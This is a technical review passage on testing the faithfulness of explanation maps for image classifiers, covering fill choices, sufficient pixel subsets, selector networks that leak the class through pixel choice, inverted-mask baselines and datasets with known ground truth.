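The SEAMS method from *What Pixels Are Enough?* searches for a small mask that preserves a network's output when a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the photograph replaces the pixels outside it. The paper then tested the same finished masks for ten photographs with two fills. The average probability of the class was 0.682 with grey and 0.934 with blur. For a spaniel, it rose from 0.341 with grey to 0.932 with blur, while for a carousel it hardly changed.

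The masks had an advantage with blur because the search for them had used it. The paper concludes that the shortfall with grey shows how much a mask relies on the context that blur leaves in place. The masks kept only about 2% of the image on average, so nearly all of the input was blurred. A fully blurred photograph would be a useful control, since it would show how much of the 0.934 the unblurred region adds.

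Different fills don't always produce different rankings. In October 2026, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared three methods on a ConvNeXt using the insertion score minus the deletion score:

| Method | Zeros | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM, the paper's own method | 0.466 | 0.429 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.160 |

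The three methods rank in the same order in every column, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Three methods this far apart are much less likely to change rank than the 15 or more that Picard and colleagues compared. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three fills, so its success with each is not surprising.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found in September that rankings did depend on the fill. They tested a vision transformer on 116 breast MRI scans, using three fills and attention masking, which keeps the network from using the covered patches at all. Here are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

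| Method | Black | White | Lowest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients, and Grad-CAM alternate as the top-scoring method, but the differences between them are well within the statistical uncertainty. With black fill (first column), every method scores about the same as a random order, and all the scores are near one third. In a three-class problem, the average would be one third if the network gave practically the same answer for every blackened scan. The black was also far darker than anything in the test scans.

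MRI scans have no colour channels, much of a scan can be dark background, and this classifier was right only 57% of the time. The study is good evidence that an extreme fill can hide real differences between explanation maps, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is for colour photographs. The same caution applies to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which used maps of defects on silicon wafers, where zero represents the background, as it does for handwritten digits. When the researchers switched from zeros to blur, a small ResNet replaced the vision transformer in first place.

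Schinagl and colleagues average over several fills, which makes it harder to choose the fill that favours one's own method. But an average can hide disagreement between fills, so it helps to report the result for each fill as well.

### When a changed label counts against the map

When many scattered patches of an image are blacked out, a change in a ResNet-50's label is almost no evidence against the explanation map, because removing patches at random or by another network's map changes the label about as often. A changed label is stronger evidence when the classifier is a vision transformer that drops the removed patches from its input, or when a compact region fails to preserve the label with several different fills.

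A good control is another region of the same size, tested with the same fill. If that region preserves the label and the map's region doesn't, the fill alone can't explain the failure. Such regions often exist, since Chockler and colleagues' search found small ones for a ResNet-50 despite the fill. The two regions should also be similarly compact. Otherwise the map's region may fail only because its pixels are scattered.

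This control also gives a rough estimate of how many failures across a dataset are due to the maps. Suppose the top 10% of each map preserves the label for 60% of the images, while a search that includes the map's own region among its candidates finds a region of that size that preserves the label for 90%. In 30% of the images, the map missed a region that works with this fill. In the remaining 10%, no region the search tried was enough, so the failure may be due to the fill, the size limit or the search itself. The 30% is probably a little too high, because a search that tries many regions will sometimes find one that preserves the label by chance. Retesting the regions it finds with a second fill would remove many of these chance results.

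## When the prediction survives but the explanation misleads

Some regions preserve the label whether the rest of the image is replaced with black, grey or a blur. Kelly and Chockler call a region a multi-context sufficient explanation if it preserves the label for every replacement in a chosen set. Even such a region can give people a false idea of how the classifier works.

### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

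Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest sets of pixels that keep a classifier confident. A sufficient input subset, in their terms, is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability of the predicted class, x_S is the image with the average colour everywhere outside S, and τ is a chosen confidence, such as 0.99. This is a stricter requirement than keeping the label. The search has four steps:

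1. Cover each visible pixel in turn and record the classifier's confidence.
2. Permanently cover the pixel whose loss does the least damage.
3. Repeat until nothing is visible. The order of removal ranks the pixels.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

On CIFAR-10, with τ at 0.99, Carter and colleagues found that the average subset covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, depending on the network. Those 22 to 26 pixels, out of 1,024, look like scattered coloured dots to a person. Overconfidence explains only part of why the subsets are so small. After the researchers recalibrated the networks so that confidence matched accuracy more closely, the subsets for the two ResNets grew to only 2.9% and 3.5% of the image.

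For their main comparison they kept the top 5% of pixels in every image. These are the accuracies for a ResNet18:

| Visible pixels | Original network | New network trained on such images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | – |
| Top 5% from the search | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people looked at 100 of the images with 5% of the pixels visible and named the right class 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. With half of the pixels visible, they were right 68.2% of the time.

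So these subsets pass the keep-only test and easily beat random pixels. The last row also shows that random pixels contain information, since a new network can learn to use them. The original network performs at chance on them, probably because it was never trained on images that are 95% fill.

An ImageNet photograph in this study has 89,401 pixels, so the same search would take about four billion runs of the classifier. The researchers therefore used gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time. Inception v3 reached 90% confidence with an average of 9.1% of each photograph, and the chosen pixels were often outside the object. They followed the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light. Across 1,000 photographs, they were concentrated along the borders of the image.

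The border result may be partly due to the search method. On CIFAR-10, the original search selected many pixels along the bottom edge for ResNet20, but the selected pixels moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. On a ResNet18, the gradient version selected many pixels at the edges, unlike the original search. All of these pixel subsets are sufficient for the prediction, so the researchers regard all of the maps as accurate. But if two searches on the same network select pixels in different places, neither map can show which parts of the image the network usually relies on.

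### Faithful to a network with odd habits?

Carter and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the network rather than the explanation. If a network responds to meaningless pixels, a faithful method has to show them, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would hide the problem. This is a good reason not to reject a map just because it looks odd.

However, the reply assumes that the network uses the same pixels when given the whole photograph, which the search never tests. The 51 visible pixels are unaltered, but the other 973 are fill. To rank the pixels, the search tries about half a million altered copies of each image and always continues from the ones with the highest confidence. It can easily end up with a combination of pixels and fill that just happens to trigger a response in this particular network.

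Two of the study's results suggest that an explanation can mislead even when it preserves the prediction. The networks were slightly more confident on the subsets than on the full images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. A second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, recognised only 25.8% of the first one's subsets, although networks of this type are about equally accurate on full images.

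These pixels are therefore enough for the first network when everything else is average, but that doesn't show that the network predicted "ship" for the full photograph because of them. If covering the same pixels in the full photograph leaves the label and the confidence unchanged, the explanation is misleading, even if those pixels alone reliably produce the same label. The search can also set aside each subset it finds and continue on the remaining pixels. Each further subset shows that the network can stay confident without the earlier ones.

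Subset size is also an unreliable warning sign. On CIFAR-10, correctly classified images had larger subsets than misclassified ones at every confidence threshold. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found the opposite on ImageNet, where wrong predictions needed slightly larger regions. The studies used different datasets, networks and search methods, and one required subsets to produce high confidence while the other required only the same label.

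Training can reduce the problem. When Carter and colleagues switched off a random 20% of pixels during training and testing, the subsets grew. The ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones.

### When the choice of pixels gives the answer away

Carter and colleagues take the success of the newly trained networks as evidence that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns in CIFAR-10. Another of their results suggests that me-too learning is a more likely explanation, meaning that the new networks may be copying the answers of the network that chose the pixels. ResNet20, which is much smaller than ResNet18 despite its name, reaches 92.5% accuracy when trained on full images. When trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 had selected, it reached 94.9%, almost exactly the ResNet18's own accuracy on those subsets.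 Removing 95% of each image is unlikely to make a network better at recognising photographs, so the selection must have passed on some of the larger network's answer through the pixels' positions, their colours or both.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied an extreme form of this problem. Methods such as L2X train two networks together. A selector looks at the full image and chooses which pixels to show, and a predictor sees only those pixels and names the class. One common version of the training maximises the average of

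log P(correct class | visible pixels) − λ · (number of visible pixels)

where λ is the price of each pixel. This seems to reward small, informative regions. But the selector has seen the whole image, so it can classify the image itself and use the position of a pixel as a code. For instance, one pixel near the top could stand for "0", another for "1", and so on. The predictor then only has to learn the code, provided it can tell a visible pixel from a covered one.

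Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution to this training problem shows at most one pixel. The code is easier to build for colour photographs because they have far more pixels than there are classes. Even 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, enough to give each of ImageNet's thousand classes its own pair.

To detect such codes, the researchers trained an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being visible, so it had no code to learn. On MNIST, the accuracies were:

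| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one visible pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what an evaluator would get by answering "1" every time, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. EVAL-X was trained on practically no images with a single visible pixel, so its exact score means little. Still, no evaluator could identify the digit from one pixel 96% of the time unless the choice of pixel encoded the answer.

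The researchers' remedy, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on random masks, and trains the selector to choose pixels that this predictor can use. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the selector can't signal the answer through which pixels it picks. BASE-X uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains both networks together, so the gap between 56.9% and 86.7% is mostly due to the separate training.

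In a task to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, where guessing would score about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X had 3.57. The rankings show which selections make sense to doctors, but like pointing game results, they aren't evidence of what the network uses.

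A jointly trained selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose a bird's species depends on its beak when the bird is on water and on its feet when the bird is on land. The selector can use the water to choose the beak, then show only the beak. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which others mattered, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

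### Learned selectors, LIME and gradients

A private code works only if the network evaluating the mask has learned it. In a strict keep-only test, that network is the original classifier, which hasn't learned the code, so a single coded pixel would normally fail to preserve the prediction. The danger is greatest when a method reports the accuracy of its own predictor, or when researchers train a new network on the masks, as ROAR does. Jethani and colleagues point out that such a network can learn the code from the masks.

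LIME and plain gradients are less likely to produce masks that give away the class, because they don't train a selector across many images and so no training process rewards such masks. Their masks can still give away the class by accident. For example, a retrained network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole left when a mask removes a bird.

An independent evaluator helps with any of these methods. *Don't be fooled* (2023) trains one to predict the true label from masked inputs. It then feeds the evaluator the top 1%, 2% and so on of each explanation's features and measures the probability the evaluator assigns to the true label.

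But such an evaluator can't detect every misleading selection. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words from film reviews that are generally more common with the predicted label, without examining how the model had processed the review. Ten such words were enough for an accuracy of 83.7% under EVAL-X. The evaluator is right to accept these words because they support the label, but they may not have influenced the model's decision. That experiment used text, but choosing patches of blue for every photograph labelled "ship" might have the same effect.

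### Several regions for one prediction

Even a correctly identified region can mislead people who assume it is the only one. In the max version of the toy dog classifier, either ear is enough to produce the label, but someone shown only the left ear may wrongly expect the label to change when that ear is covered.

Real photographs often have more than one region that can support a classifier's prediction on its own. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched combinations of patches for minimal regions that keep most of a VGG network's confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches, for regions that keep at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region when two regions were allowed to share one patch. The true share may be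 higher, because the patches are large and the search was a beam search, which keeps only the most promising combinations at each step and can miss regions.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) argues that showing a single region can hide a classification error that a second region would reveal. It also warns that if the confidence threshold is low enough, any combination of patches counts as an explanation. A long list of sufficient regions is therefore useful only if the threshold is high.

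Two networks that make similar predictions can have quite different explanation maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson tested this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), using 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how authentic they looked. They kept the internal layers of six pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small final part of each to predict the ratings. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63.

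When the researchers retrained the final part of one network ten times, the maps changed little, with an average correlation between runs of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Between different networks, agreement was at best moderate for Grad-CAM, low for LIME and close to zero for a method that masks small squares of pixels. LIME's linear surrogates fitted moderately well, with an average R² between 0.44 and 0.60. But LIME's maps were stable from run to run, so its random sampling can't explain the disagreement between networks.

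The contrast is partly due to the design, because the retrained versions share all their internal layers and so should have similar maps. Disagreement between networks also doesn't mean that any of the maps is wrong. The two VGG networks seem to have predicted authenticity almost entirely from image quality, while the other four also picked up something specific to authenticity. If so, faithful explanations should produce different maps.

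The study shows that it is risky to assume one network's map describes the evidence in the picture, or what another equally accurate network uses. It doesn't estimate how often classifiers disagree, because its networks predicted a rating instead of a class and it didn't use the keep-only test.

### Random and inverted masks

A random region of the same size is a useful baseline for a map. An inverted mask, which gives the most weight to the pixels the method ranks least important, is a harsher baseline.

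Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, inverted the masks of COMET, a learned selector that dims unimportant pixels instead of removing them. They also tried an evenly spaced grid of visible pixels, which ignores the image's content. The classifiers learned from masked images, so the results are not preservation rates for an existing classifier. The first column gives the masks' target share of the image.

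| Dataset and visible share | Full image | Evenly spaced pixels | COMET | COMET inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| COCO-10, 40% | 89.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet, 50% | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-9, 30% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

COMET's inverted masks did about as well as its normal ones, so its accuracy is no evidence that it found the right pixels. The likely reason is that dimming pixels doesn't remove the information in them. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 200 and 100, dimming them to a tenth leaves 20 and 10. Both look nearly black to a person, but a filter with weights ten times as large gives the same output as before the dimming.

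An inverted mask could preserve the prediction because the background also contains useful evidence. To rule this out, Vandenhirtz and Vogt used images in which an object had been pasted into an unrelated scene and only the object determined the label. About 83% of the area COMET selected was on the object, against 28% for the inverted version, yet their accuracies were 89.3% and 89.6%. COMET did much worse when the researchers removed pixels completely. On COCO-10, its top 40% of pixels recovered the original prediction only about 60% of the time.

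The evenly spaced pixels have a different advantage. Keeping one pixel in five from a 224 by 224 photograph leaves about as many pixels as a 100 by 100 thumbnail has, which is plenty for recognising most objects. A classifier can use these pixels well if it has learned from such images, but otherwise it may fail completely, as Carter and colleagues' ResNet18 did on random pixels.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt's own method, P2P, avoids both problems by keeping or removing whole superpixels. It reached 89.5% on COCO-10, and 47% of the area it selected was on the object, compared with 36% for COMET. But they inverted only COMET's masks, so they did not run the check on P2P that revealed the problem with COMET.

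For a LIME or Grad-CAM map, a fair inverted mask keeps the lowest-ranked superpixels and matches the original mask in total area and fill. If the lowest-ranked superpixels preserve the label as often as the highest-ranked ones across many photographs, the preservation rate is no evidence for the ranking. A single photograph isn't enough to show this, because it may have two regions that are each sufficient to preserve the label. A map can also pass this control and still mislead. The scattered pixels on CIFAR-10 were misleading even though they beat random pixels by 85 percentage points.

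### Images with a known explanation

Researchers who build their own images can compare an explanation map directly with the right answer. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, placed simple shapes on textured backgrounds and derived the label from the shapes. Their three datasets used a striped background, a single wood texture and 5,640 different textures, respectively. They trained a convolutional network on each dataset, and the networks made almost no mistakes. They then ran 13 explanation methods with default settings.

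They used two measures. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn the map into the correct one by moving scores across the image, and 0 is perfect. The overlap adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, after scaling both maps to the same total, and 1 is perfect. Here are the averages for nine of the methods:

| Method | Distance, stripes | Distance, many textures | Overlap, many textures |
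|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Plain gradient | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.442 | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.394 | 0.015 |

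Apart from SmoothGrad, the methods that work back from the output to the pixels did best by distance, and LIME was near the bottom. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from Chockler and colleagues' keep-only search, where LIME and Grad-CAM needed far less of a photograph than integrated gradients. Small shapes with exact outlines favour pixel-level maps, while the keep-only test favours compact regions, so the same method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

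Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the masking methods' poor results to unfamiliar images. The results for RISE support this explanation, since its distance fell from 0.913 to 0.302 once the backgrounds varied and the network had presumably learned to ignore them. The default settings may also have hurt LIME and KernelSHAP.

Guided backpropagation ranked first, though its overlap of 0.245 is far from 1. Its ranking is somewhat suspect because its maps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. A method that marks conspicuous shapes would do well here even if its maps didn't depend on the network. Running guided backpropagation on an untrained network would have shown how much of its score came from the shapes alone.

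### Does the network use the planted feature?

These comparisons assume that the network uses the whole of every shape, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. For example, a network could distinguish squares from circles by the squares' corners alone. A faithful map would then highlight only the corners and get a lower score for leaving out the rest of the square.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removed this doubt for simple tabular data by setting the networks' weights by hand, so that each network computes one known function of its inputs. In some networks, one input changes the weight of another (an interaction) or cancels it (a conflict). The table shows the mean squared error of the attribution scores, so 0 is perfect. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

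| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Every method explains a weighted sum correctly, but the linear surrogates are less accurate once inputs depend on each other. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so much of KernelSHAP's extra error probably comes from how it estimates it. But Lee and colleagues derived the reference scores by replacing inputs with a baseline value, which favours methods that also compare inputs with that baseline.

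Testing explanations against known answers can also reveal faulty software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none, and the researchers traced this to a normalisation step in Captum, a widely used library. Applying the step correctly reduced the error to zero.

For images, Lee and colleagues had to train the networks, so the doubt returns. They placed shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced dataset, every object appeared equally often with every background. In the imbalanced one, some objects came mostly with particular backgrounds, so a network could use the background as a shortcut. They tested only DeepLIFT, input × gradient and integrated gradients, and measured how much of the attribution fell on the object:

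| Network | Balanced | Imbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94–96% | 50–53% |
| Vision transformer | 68–71% | 49–58% |

The drop for the convolutional network is a good sign, because the maps moved to the background when the background became useful. For the vision transformer on balanced images, about 30% of the attribution fell on the background. The maps may be wrong, or the transformer may respond to the background. It was only 82% accurate, so it hadn't learned the intended rule perfectly. Lee and colleagues suspect that transformers attend more freely to distant patches, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

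Swapping the background behind an unchanged object would help test a map that highlights the background. If the transformer's class scores barely change across many backgrounds, the highlighting is an error in the map, and if they change a lot, the map reflects a real effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test is stricter because they cut the connections to part of the image, so nothing in that part can affect the prediction. But their test only detects maps that mark pixels the network can't use, and it doesn't show which of the remaining pixels produced the label.
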